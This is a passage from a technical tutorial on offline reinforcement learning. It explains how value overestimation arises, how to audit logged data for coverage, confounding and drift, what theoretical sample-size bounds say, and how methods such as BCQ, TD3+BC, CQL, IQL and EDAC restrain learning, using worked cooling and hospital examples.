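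The benchmark paper's explanation is that Agarwal and colleagues' data were more diverse, because they came from a player that changed as it learned. The amount of data matters less. On five games, Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN and REM on a random tenth of their recordings, about 5 million steps, and both still roughly matched the online player. That sample was half the size of the benchmark's dataset but covered the player's whole training. Performance collapsed when they used only 1% of the data.

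The two results are therefore compatible. Recordings of a player in training include many tempting mistakes and their corrections. A log from one fixed controller contains far fewer, and most industrial logs come from fixed controllers. Performance also declined with too much training, so Agarwal and colleagues tested their learners in the live game at regular intervals to decide when to stop. A hospital or power plant could not run such tests.

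### Warning signs in training

The clearest sign of failure is a Q-value higher than any achievable return. An engineer can calculate this limit before training by dividing the largest possible reward by 1 − γ. In van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari experiments, rewards could not exceed 1 and γ was 0.99, so any estimate above 100 had to be wrong. In the cooling example the limit is 0, and the Q-value for the switched-off fan exceeds it on the first pass. In the Atari experiments, 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced values outside the possible range. Across all the experiments, estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100, but those learners were still collecting data, and a batch learner may not recover.

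Achievable returns are usually far below this limit, so it also helps to compare the estimates with the returns in the log. A good policy may exceed the logged returns somewhat by combining the best parts of several episodes, but estimates far above them are suspicious. When Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot, the Q-values were huge while the policy's actual returns were negative, and larger batches did not close the gap between the two.

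Another sign is that value estimates keep rising while the policy's actions move away from the recorded ones. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this drift and explains that the highest estimate often belongs to an action outside the data. In Yue and colleagues' diverging runs, the chosen actions moved to the edge of the permitted range, the equivalent of running a fan only fully on or fully off. Engineers can check for this without deploying the policy by comparing its choices in recorded states with the old controller's.

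Results may also swing between checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training. Yue and colleagues retested Diff-QL, a batch method whose published scores on six simulated maze tasks averaged 75.4 using the best result from each training run. The average over the last ten checkpoints was 29.6, and on one maze the score fell from 79.8 to 0. Measuring these swings requires live trials, but the recorded states are enough to check for large changes in the recommended actions from one checkpoint to the next.

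Training error is a poor guide to the accuracy of Q-values because it measures only how well the estimates match their own targets. In Park and colleagues' combination lock, the ordinary learner and the 64-step learner had similar training errors, but the ordinary learner's Q-values were much further from the truth. A learner can also fail when its Q-values look normal. Ostrovski and colleagues saw strong and growing overestimation in only about 12 of their 57 games, although the passive learner did badly in many more.

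## Checking what the batch can support

A batch learner can fail because of its algorithm or because of problems in its data that no algorithm can fix. An engineer can find many of these data problems before training by asking how the data was collected.

### Who chose the actions, and which ones are missing

A thirty-day cooling log may mix data from the usual control rule, a few days of manual operation during maintenance, and a short trial of a new controller. The engineer needs to know which source produced each row, what information that source used, and how likely it was to pick each action. Methods that reweight the data divide by these probabilities, so errors matter most for rare actions. If the true probability was 1% and the engineer's estimate is 0.5%, the row counts twice as much as it should. If the log omits the probabilities, the engineer can estimate them with a model that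 predicts the action from the state.

The next step is to count the actions within each state, because totals for the whole log can hide gaps. If the engineer sorts the log's 8,640 rows into ten temperature bands and five fan speeds, the 50 combinations hold 173 rows each on average. But if a fixed rule set the fan speed from the temperature, ten combinations hold all the rows and 40 hold none, even though every fan speed appears often overall. Such a table is impractical with 50 sensors, but a model that predicts the recorded action from the state can serve a similar purpose. If its predictions are almost perfect, the log contains almost no alternatives to compare.

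More data from the same source does not fill these gaps. To bound the resulting loss, Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, imagine a system in which every unrecorded action leads to a dead end, with no reward from that step on. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and the best policy takes an unrecorded action at step 5 in a tenth of episodes. In the imagined system, it loses the rewards from steps 5 to 20 in those episodes, which total up to 16. The bound on the loss therefore includes 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, however many episodes the batch contains.

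### Hidden confounding

A batch can contain plenty of every action and still mislead if the decision-maker saw something that the record omits. This is hidden confounding. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have identical recorded measurements, but half of them look very ill to the doctor at the bedside. The doctor gives a strong drug to 80% of the patients who look very ill and to 20% of the others. In this invented example the drug helps both groups:

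| Appearance (not recorded) | Treatment | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | Drug | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Very ill | No drug | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less ill | Drug | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Less ill | No drug | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All, as recorded | Drug | 500 | 335 (67%) |
| All, as recorded | No drug | 500 | 410 (82%) |

Giving the drug to everyone would raise survival from 70% to 77.5%, but in the record the drug appears to lower survival by 15 percentage points. A learner trained on the record would therefore withhold the drug, and adding a million more patients treated in the same way would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Checking the action counts would not reveal the problem, because exactly half of the patients received the drug, as in a randomised trial.

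The standard theory assumes that the recorded state has the Markov property, which rules out unrecorded factors that influence both the actions and their outcomes. This assumption is safe when the behaviour policy was a program that read only logged sensors, but doubtful when people made the decisions, so the audit should include asking them what they looked at. For example, an operator who knows that a large computing job starts at noon may turn the fans up beforehand, and the log will then show fast fans followed by rising temperatures.

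It is best to add the missing information to the record or to randomise some of the decisions. If neither is possible, the engineer can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In the example, the two recorded survival rates would be equal, at 74%, if the doctor gave the drug to 60% of the very ill and 40% of the others. If the doctor favoured the very ill more strongly than that, the drug would look harmful. Clinicians can then judge whether such a strong preference is plausible.

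### Reconstructed rewards and changing systems

Many logs contain no reward column because nobody had defined the task when logging began. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward for a new task may not be available when the data are collected, and that feedback may also arrive late. An engineer can reconstruct the reward if it depends only on recorded quantities. Theory often assumes that it does, and Chen and colleagues treat the reward function as known exactly.

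Adding more rows doesn't average out errors in a reconstructed reward as it does random noise. Suppose the cooling log has no power meter, and the formula that replaces it overstates the reward for one fan speed by 0.5 per step. A policy that always uses that speed will look better than it is by 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. The same error on every action would do no harm, since it would raise all Q-values equally. The true reward is therefore worth measuring for a sample of rows that includes every type of action. Missing outcomes need the same care, because if patients on one treatment leave the hospital's records more often than patients on another, the remaining records don't allow a fair comparison of the two.

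The system may also have changed during recording. As a filter clogs, for example, a fan at 80% moves less air in June than it did in January. Records from fusion reactors drift in this way too. Chen and colleagues' theory for fixed-length episodes lets the system behave differently at different steps, but the pattern must be the same in every episode. To test for drift, an engineer can train a model on some of the January rows to predict the next state, then compare its errors on the other January rows with its errors on similar states in June. Discarding old rows removes outdated behaviour but also some of the rare actions. If the cause of the drift is known, adding it to the state, for example as the filter's age, is often better.

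### Measuring coverage

Once the records pass these checks, the question is whether they contain enough of what a good policy would do. Theorists measure this with the coverage coefficient, C⋆, also called single-policy concentrability. For episodes of H steps, Chen and colleagues define it as

C⋆ = max over h, s, a of d⋆ₕ(s, a) / dᵇₕ(s, a)

Here d⋆ₕ(s, a) is how often the best policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and dᵇₕ(s, a) is the same frequency for the process that generated the batch. Suppose that at step 3 the best cooling policy is at 24 °C and sets the fan to 80% in half of its episodes, while the old controller did this in a tenth of its own. The ratio d⋆ₕ/dᵇₕ is then 5. If the best policy also meets a rare hot state in 1% of episodes, and the right response to it appears in only 0.02% of the batch's episodes, the ratio there is 50. C⋆ is the largest ratio over all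 steps, states and actions, so it is at least 50.

The coefficient is never below 1. When it is close to 1, the recorded decisions are nearly optimal and copying them may be enough. It is infinite if the best policy includes an action that the old policy never took.

Small differences between policies can compound over a long episode. Suppose the best policy follows a single path, and any other action leaves that path for good. If the behaviour policy picks the right action 90% of the time, about 12% of its episodes are still on the path after 20 steps, so C⋆ is about 8. If it picks the right action half the time, about one episode in a million is still on the path, and C⋆ is about a million.

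Nobody can calculate C⋆ from the batch alone, because it depends on the best policy, which the learner is trying to find. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends instead estimating the ratios for a candidate policy and checking their highest values and the effective sample size. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information. As a rule of thumb, Steier considers an estimate below 30 adequate, asks for extra validation between 30 and 100, and advises against deployment above 100. These thresholds are rough because the ratio a batch can support also depends on its size. A ratio of 100 may be harmless with a billion rows, whereas a ratio of 10 can be too much with a few hundred.

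### Pessimism

The theory's remedy for uneven coverage is pessimism, which means valuing uncertain actions at the low end of what the data allow. Chen and colleagues show why it is needed with a single choice between two actions. The first is worth 1 on average and the second is worth 0, and each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The batch contains the first action N − 1 times and the second only once, so it covers the best action almost perfectly. Even so, a learner that picks the action with the higher average reward in the batch loses at least 0.075 on average, however large N is, because the single reward observed for the second action is sometimes high by chance.

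A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them:

penalty = √( 2 log(4A/δ) / Nₐ )

A is the number of actions, Nₐ is how often action a occurs, and δ is the chance of error the user accepts. With A = 2, δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.1 for the common action and 3.2 for the rare one. The rare action now scores higher only if its single reward exceeds about 4.1, which happens less than once in 40,000 batches.

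For sequences of decisions, the same idea gives value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB):

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state at each step, and estimate from these rows how likely each next state is.
2. Start at the last step. For each state and action, add the reward to the estimated average value of the next state, subtract the penalty, and replace any negative result with zero.
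3. Take the highest result in each state as that state's value.
4. Move one step earlier and repeat. The final policy picks the action with the highest penalised value.

An action with no rows receives the maximum penalty, so its value drops to zero and the policy avoids it whenever a recorded action has a positive value. For an action with N rows, a simple penalty is proportional to H/√N, because the remaining return could lie anywhere between 0 and H. A sharper penalty is proportional to √(variance/N) + H/N, where the variance is that of the next state's value. Suppose H = 20, an action has 400 rows, and the value of the next state is 9 or 11 with equal probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the simple penalty is 1 and the sharper one is 0.1.

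Pessimism explains why the batch has to cover only one good policy. If the penalties are large enough, the penalised value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The algorithm chose that policy because its penalised value was the highest, so the best policy's penalised value cannot be higher. The best policy's penalised value, in turn, falls short of its true value by at most twice the penalties along its own path. Together these facts give

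loss ≤ 2 × (sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet)

Penalties elsewhere do not appear in the bound. The batch can lack data on many bad actions, because the algorithm will not choose them. Older theory required data on everything that any policy might do. However, pessimism also rejects excellent actions that occur only a few times in the log.

### How many episodes are enough

The bound on the loss implies a sample size. If the best policy visits a state with frequency d⋆, a batch of K episodes contains that policy's action there at least about Kd⋆/C⋆ times, so the simple penalty is at most about H√(C⋆/(Kd⋆)). Weighting the penalty by d⋆ and summing over S states gives at most H√(SC⋆/K) per step, or H²√(SC⋆/K) over the episode. For a loss of at most ε, the batch therefore needs about H⁴SC⋆/ε² episodes.

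The sharper penalty saves a factor of H, because the variances along an episode add up to at most H² instead of H³. This gives the rate that Chen and colleagues report for VI-LCB, up to constants and logarithms:

K ≈ H³SC⋆ / ε²

It is the minimax rate, meaning that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problem of this size. With 100 states, 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 20, and ε = 2 allows a loss of a tenth of that. The formula then gives:

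| C⋆ | Steps | ε | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 400,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 10 million |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 800,000 |

Halving the permitted loss quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of steps doubles it, provided the permitted loss stays at a tenth of the maximum return. The amount also depends on the algorithm. For a pessimistic version of Q-learning with the simple penalty, Chen and colleagues give a guarantee whose data requirement grows with H⁵, which would raise the first figure to 160 million.

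A team that can collect a new batch isn't limited to the C⋆ of the old controller's data. Li and colleagues designed a collection scheme that needs about H³SA/ε² episodes when ε is small, even if the team specifies the reward afterwards. In the example, that is 2 million episodes with ten actions. This number is enough for a moderate number of possible rewards. A guarantee for every conceivable reward takes 100 times as many episodes, because the requirement is multiplied again by the number of states.

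### Why the worst case is not a forecast

A cooling unit that makes one decision every five minutes would take 76 years to record 400,000 episodes of 20 steps. A shorter log may still be useful. Yin and Wang note that batch methods often perform far better in practice than such bounds suggest.

One reason is that C⋆ describes only the worst ratio. Yin and Wang derive a bound that instead adds up a separate term for each state and action, proportional to

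d⋆ × √( variance / (K dᵇ) )

In the coverage example above, the ratio was 50 for the rare hot state and 5 for the common state. If their variances are equal, the rare state still contributes less than half as much to this sum as the common one, because the best policy seldom visits it.

The variance also differs between tasks. It is zero in a deterministic system, where one observation of an action shows what that action always does. Yin and Wang show that with K episodes, the error is then proportional to 1/K instead of 1/√K, so 100 times as many episodes cut the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. If only a few steps of an episode are random, the amount of data needed depends mostly on those steps. Many machines are much closer to deterministic than patients or markets are.

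The formula also treats every state as unrelated to the others, as if measurements at 24.0 °C gave no information about 24.1 °C. A model that generalises between similar states can work with fewer rows if the states are similar in the way it assumes.

Real tasks can also need more data than the formula suggests, because it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which may be large, and assumes that the records pass the audit. If there is hidden confounding or the system has changed, even 10 million episodes may not be enough.

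### When there are too many states to count

Fifty sensors with ten distinguishable readings each have 10⁵⁰ possible combinations, so a bound that grows with the number of states, S, is useless for them. In supervised learning, the amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the model, not the number of possible inputs. Theorists hoped the same would be true of batch RL if the model can represent the correct Q-values (realizability) and the data have good coverage. Three results show that versions of these conditions are not enough. Each result uses specially constructed systems, so it limits what any algorithm can guarantee but doesn't show what usually happens.

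Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that a weighted sum of d known features gives the exact Q-values of every policy, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even then, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value with reasonable accuracy, and finding a good policy is similarly hard.

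With d = 8, the construction has five states at each step, and the batch contains rows from only four of them. The features fix the fifth state's value at half the sum of the other four values. Those four are equal for the relevant action, so the fifth state's value is twice each of them. That action leads from each of the four states to the fifth state of the next step, so an error at the last step doubles with every step back towards the start. After 20 steps the error is about a million times larger, and making it small again takes about a trillion samples.

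Wang and colleagues identify two assumptions, either of which makes learning possible again. The first is that the batch is close to what the policy under evaluation would visit. Mismatches multiply across steps, so over 20 steps a factor of 1.1 per step grows to only 6.7, while a factor of 2 grows to about a million. The second is completeness, which means that whenever the model can represent an estimate for the next step, it can also represent the exact Bellman target calculated from that estimate. Each regression then has a target that the model can fit without systematic error.

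Completeness is harder to secure than realizability. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains that enlarging a model never makes it lose the correct Q-values but can break completeness, because the added functions produce new targets that the model may not be able to fit, so a bigger neural network is not automatically safer. Pessimism does not help with an unsuitable model either because, as Steier points out, the model's bias does not show up as uncertainty where data are plentiful, and the penalty stays small. Steier suggests fitting the values by regression and checking whether the errors in the Bellman equation on held-out rows grow with the horizon, which would indicate that the model needs better features.

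Learning from a batch can fail even when the batch has good coverage. Wang and colleagues' example omits a crucial state, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no policy visits any state and action more than 16 times as often as they appear in the data. There are only two candidate functions, and they include the correct Q-values of every policy. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, can lose a constant fraction of the maximum return.

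The trouble comes from rows that describe states no policy can reach. Che compares them to records of a cleaning robot sitting on a shelf, which it could never reach by itself. The learner cannot distinguish these rows from the relevant ones, and they distort its estimate of how the system behaves. Foster and colleagues found a similar barrier when real policies generated the data. The amount of data needed then grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

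Completeness restores learning here as well, and so do stronger coverage conditions. Che also describes a 2024 result by Tkachuk and others that keeps the assumptions of broad coverage and linear Q-values for every policy, but requires whole episodes from a real policy. Whole episodes exclude unreachable states and let the learner add up several recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate. This is a good reason to keep a log's rows in their original order. The guarantee is still far from practical, because it needs about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² episodes, where C measures coverage of all policies. With C = 2, H = 20, d = 10 and ε = 2, that is about 50 trillion episodes.

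The remaining hope was to combine completeness with coverage of just the best policy, which is all that pessimism needs when the states can be counted. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved that this is not enough in general. Their learner has only four candidate functions, which satisfy both realizability and completeness, and C⋆ is at most 2. It still needs on the order of

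(1/ε) × min( √S, 1/Δ² )

samples, where Δ is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, that is a million divided by ε.

In the construction, the first choice leads to one of two branches, and perfect play earns 1 at the end of either. In the good branch, the recorded final action earns 1. In the other, it earns nothing, and the learner would have to guess between two unrecorded actions, one of which gives −2. The branches have so many intermediate states that the same one rarely appears twice in the batch, so the learner cannot tell from separate rows which first choice leads where. The only other clue is a difference of Δ in the first reward. Confusing two actions that differ in value by only 0.001 usually loses 0.001, but here it loses about half a point. Recording whole episodes does not remove the difficulty when the horizon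 is long, because a similar bound still applies.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner must both estimate the Q-values well and choose safely among the estimates that remain plausible. Suppose two value functions both fit the data. Under the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. In a common form of pessimism, the learner adopts the function whose best action has the lowest value. That is the second function, so the learner picks y and loses 1 if the first function is correct. If the learner instead picks the action with the highest worst-case value, it picks x and loses at most 0.02.

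Liu and colleagues give three ways to make the choice manageable, provided the Q-values can also be estimated accurately, as completeness allows. The first is to assume that the best action is clearly better than the next best, so that Δ is not tiny. The second, for continuous actions such as fan speeds, is to assume that the value falls steadily with distance from the best setting, so that any setting with nearly the best value must be close to it. The third is to change the objective by penalising a policy for departing from a given reference policy. The required data then grow only with 1/ε², but the guarantee applies to the return after the penalty, so the learned policy is compared with the best policy that stays reasonably close to the reference. Liu and colleagues use this third approach to give the first sample-size guarantee beyond countable states for conservative Q-learning, a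 widely used practical method.

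## Restraining value learning to what the data show

Pessimism based on counting actions in each state does not work with fifty sensors, so practical methods restrain a neural network in other ways. Most train a *critic*, which estimates Q-values, and an *actor*, which chooses actions. They differ in how they keep the critic's unreliable estimates for unrecorded actions from influencing the actor.

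Suppose that in one state the log contains action A 800 times, action B 200 times and action C never. Each action ends the episode, so its value is its average reward, which is 10 for A and 12 for B. C's true value is 5, but the network extrapolates from other states and estimates 15. A good batch learner should pick B, but ordinary Q-learning picks C. With γ = 0.9, it also passes a value of 13.5 back to the previous state, instead of the 10.8 that B would give.

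### Considering only plausible actions: BCQ

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), takes the maximum only over actions that resemble recorded ones. If the states can be counted, the maximum excludes any action that the batch does not contain in that state. In the example, BCQ compares A with B and picks B. For a deterministic system and a batch of whole episodes, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

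Continuous actions such as motor forces almost never repeat exactly, so BCQ also trains a generative model, a network that produces actions like those recorded in a given state. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw some rows from the batch and train the generative model to reproduce their actions.
2. For each row's next state s′, generate n candidate actions.
3. Let a small "perturbation" network adjust each candidate by at most Φ.
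4. Score the candidates with two Q-networks and compute the target y.
5. Train both Q-networks to minimise (y − Q(s, a))², and train the perturbation network to raise the Q-value within its limit.

The target is

y = r + γ maxᵢ [ w × lower estimate(s′, aᵢ) + (1 − w) × higher estimate(s′, aᵢ) ]

The original experiments used n = 10 and w = 0.75. A candidate that the two Q-networks value at 10 and 14 then scores 11, while one that both value at 12 scores 12, so the learner tends to favour actions on which the networks agree.

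BCQ stays closer to the recorded actions when n, the number of candidate actions it samples, and Φ, the limit on how far it can adjust each one, are small. It copies the recorded actions when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and becomes Q-learning when n is large and Φ spans the whole action range. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, performance dropped and the value estimates became unstable.

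BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tasks. In one, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, and BCQ did much better than that expert. Its weak point is the generative model. With slightly different settings, value estimates in some runs became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to generate actions unlike the recorded ones, and that taking the maximum would then favour those actions whenever the critic overestimated their value.

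### Charging for distance: TD3+BC and ReBRAC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the generative model. They took the online algorithm TD3 and added a behaviour-cloning term to the actor's objective. The result, TD3+BC, trains the actor π to maximise

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The change takes one line of code, and the only other one is to rescale each sensor reading to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic learns as in TD3, which *SelfBC* (2024) sets out:

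1. For each sampled row, let a slowly updated copy of the actor choose an action in the next state, and add a little random noise to it.
2. Compute the target y = r + γ × (the lower of the two Q-values for that action).
3. Train both Q-networks to minimise (Q(s, a) − y)².
4. Update the actor on the objective above.

A larger weight λ lets the policy move further from the recorded actions. If the estimated value changes by k per unit of action, the best compromise lies λk/2 away from the recorded action. In the cooling example, the straight line that led the policy to switch off the fan had a slope of −19.5 over the full range of fan speeds, and the average recorded speed was 80%. With λ = 0.01, the penalty holds the fan at about 70%. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak and the fan goes off again. The slope depends on the units of the reward, so doubling every reward would double the distance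 from the recorded action. TD3+BC therefore normalises the Q-values so that one setting of λ can serve several datasets.

The squared penalty pulls the actor towards the average recorded action, even if that action was poor, which is a serious handicap when the log contains few good decisions. On D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot datasets, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert scores 100. In its hardest tasks, called AntMaze, a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal of a maze. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so a learner must join useful parts of different episodes. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that TD3+BC scored 0 on both of the largest maze datasets, even after extensive tuning.

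Their own version, ReBRAC, also penalises the critic. The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − β₁(π(s) − a)², and the critic's target becomes

y = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − β₂ (a′ − â′)² ]

where a′ is the actor's next action and â′ is the recorded one. If the actor would run the fan at 40% where the log has 80%, the squared difference is 0.16, and β₂ = 10 takes 1.6 off the next state's value. Earlier states then become less attractive if they lead to places where the actor would leave the data. With separate weights, an engineer can leave the actor fairly free while keeping the value estimates low, or the reverse.

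ReBRAC also adopts several design changes from other papers, including a third hidden layer, larger training batches on some tasks, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic and helps prevent extreme extrapolation. On the mazes it raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999, because otherwise a reward at the end of a long route is discounted to almost nothing at the start. Together these changes raised the average maze score from 28.7 to 76.8, and the average over 18 walking and running datasets from 70.3 to 81.2. Results on the largest mazes still varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Tarasov and colleagues tuned β₁ and β₂ by testing policies in the simulator, which would not be possible at a power plant.

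### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions: CQL

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the actor alone and changed the critic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions ] + ½ (Bellman error)²

The first term in the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value, so reducing it pushes down whichever actions currently look best. The second raises the actions in the log. The weight α, which has nothing to do with the learning rate, governs caution. Each training step works as follows:

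1. Draw rows from the batch and compute the usual Bellman targets.
2. In each row's state, evaluate all the actions, or a random sample of them if actions are continuous.
3. Update the Q-network on the combined loss.
4. With continuous actions, also update the actor to prefer higher Q-values.

When the Q-values are stored in a table, each update shifts the target for an action by −α(μ/b − 1), where b is the action's share of the log in that state and μ is its probability under a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp Q. This lowers the values of actions that are more likely under that policy than in the log and raises the values of less likely ones.

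For the three-action state, the estimates settle where these shifts balance the errors. With α = 1, B has μ = 0.512 and a 0.2 share of the log, so its estimate drops by 0.512/0.2 − 1 = 1.56, from 12 to 10.44. A has μ = 0.488 and a 0.8 share, so its estimate rises by 0.39 to 10.39. C's estimate keeps falling because there is no reward data to hold it up, and it would fall in the same way if C's true value were 50. The fall slows as C's share under μ approaches zero.

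B's estimate is now only 0.05 higher than A's. With α = 5, the estimates are 10.6 for A and 9.7 for B, so CQL picks the common action over the better one. A's estimate is also above its true value of 10. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and under mild conditions, the policy's average estimated value is no higher than its true value, but this does not hold for every action. The α required for the guarantee falls as the data grow, which is a reason to use a smaller α with a large log.

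The restraint also works with neural networks. On three batches from a simulated hopping robot, CQL underestimated the policy's actual returns by 7 to 43 points. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 ordinary Q-networks still overestimated them by about 2,500 to 885,000 points. CQL also helped when trained on 1% of the recorded Atari play, where the performance of Agarwal and colleagues' learners had collapsed. On the game Q\*bert, it scored about 14,000, compared with less than 400 for QR-DQN and REM.

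CQL typically fails in the same way it did with α = 5. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings with increasing amounts of random behaviour on two simulated robots, and CQL's scores fell as the random share grew. Good actions had become rare in the data, so CQL lowered its value estimates for them much as it does for unrecorded actions.

CQL's performance also depends on implementation details. When Fujimoto and Gu removed its less publicised adjustments, such as an initial phase of pure imitation, scores dropped sharply on many tasks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL significantly by sampling 50 actions instead of 10 for each distribution in the penalty, slowing the actor's learning and changing the network's activation function. Removing the function that squashes actions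 into their permitted range reduced performance by 17%.

### Never asking about unrecorded actions: IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never using the critic's estimate of C during training, though that estimate may still be far off. It instead estimates the value of the best recorded action with a statistic called an *expectile* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*).

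The average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, the value m that minimises the sum of squared differences from m. An expectile minimises the same sum with each squared difference weighted by τ for numbers above m and by 1 − τ for numbers below it. At τ = 0.9, a squared difference above m counts nine times as much as an equal one below. The expectile is then 7.69, where the weighted distance to 10, 0.9 × 2.31, equals the total weighted distance to the other four numbers, 0.1 × 20.8.

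| τ | Expectile of 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 |

As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest number in the list, and it never exceeds it.

IQL trains a value network V alongside the Q-network, repeating the first three steps below until the values converge. These steps don't use the policy, so it can learn at the same time or afterwards.

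1. Fit V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions, by minimising |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u² with u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise.
2. Fit Q(s, a) by minimising (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))².
3. Move a slowly changing copy of the Q-network, which supplies the values for step 1, a little towards the current one.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with each row weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

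The separate V network keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the estimate. Suppose an action earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Its value is 10, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 18. Step 2 averages over such outcomes first, so step 1 applies the expectile only to differences between actions.

In the three-action state, V equals the behaviour policy's value of 10.4 at τ = 0.5 and rises to 11.4 at τ = 0.9. The weight β then controls how far the policy moves from the logged behaviour. At β = 0 the policy picks B 20% of the time, the same rate as in the log. That rate rises to 40% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 3.

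| Learner | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Preferred action | Value passed back at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10 | 12 | 15 | C | 13.5 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 10.1 | 11.7 | keeps falling | B | 10.5 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 10.39 | 10.44 | keeps falling | B, barely | 9.4 |
| CQL, α = 5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | keeps falling | A | 9.5 |
| IQL, τ = 0.5 | 10 | 12 | never read | depends on β | 9.4 |
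| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 10 | 12 | never read | depends on β | 10.2 |

CQL changes the value estimates, so one setting affects both the choice of action and the values of earlier states. IQL does not change the estimates for recorded actions, and it uses separate settings for the values (τ) and the policy (β).

Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for walking and running, where much of the data was already near-optimal, and τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for the mazes. A high τ was crucial in the mazes because high values have to propagate through many states to connect parts of different routes. In a smaller maze with one good route and 99 random ones, a method that evaluated only the behaviour policy lost the reward signal a few steps from the goal, while IQL's estimates were close to the true values. On the AntMaze tasks, IQL averaged 63 and CQL 51. IQL trained in about 20 minutes, compared with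 80 for CQL.

Raising τ makes the regression harder, because a few rows then receive most of the weight. IQL can also set V too high by treating differences between states as differences between actions. With continuous sensor readings, each state usually has just one recorded action, so the regression compares actions across neighbouring states. If one of those states is more favourable, its higher value is attributed to the action. Imitating recorded actions makes IQL's policy cautious, but leaves it little chance of finding a better action between or beyond them.

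### Using disagreement as the penalty: EDAC

If several Q-networks start from different random values and learn from the same log, they should agree about recorded actions and disagree about the rest. SAC-N uses this to restrain soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm whose policy keeps some randomness. As *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it trains N Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term that keeps the networks different. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, its loss is

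Σⱼ (y − Qⱼ(s, a))² + η × (similarity of the networks' slopes), with y = r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

A slope here is the direction in which a small change of action would raise a network's estimate. Each step of training does the following:

1. Let the actor choose an action in each sampled row's next state.
2. Compute the target from the lowest of the N estimates.
3. Update every Q-network on the loss above.
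4. Update the actor to raise the lowest estimate.

Using more networks makes the learner more cautious. With ten networks and normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose the networks' estimates in the three-action state have a standard deviation of 0.2 for B and 3 for C. B's lowest estimate then averages 11.7 and C's averages 10.4, so the learner picks B. With only two networks, C's lowest estimate averages 13.3, which is higher than B's, so the learner picks C.

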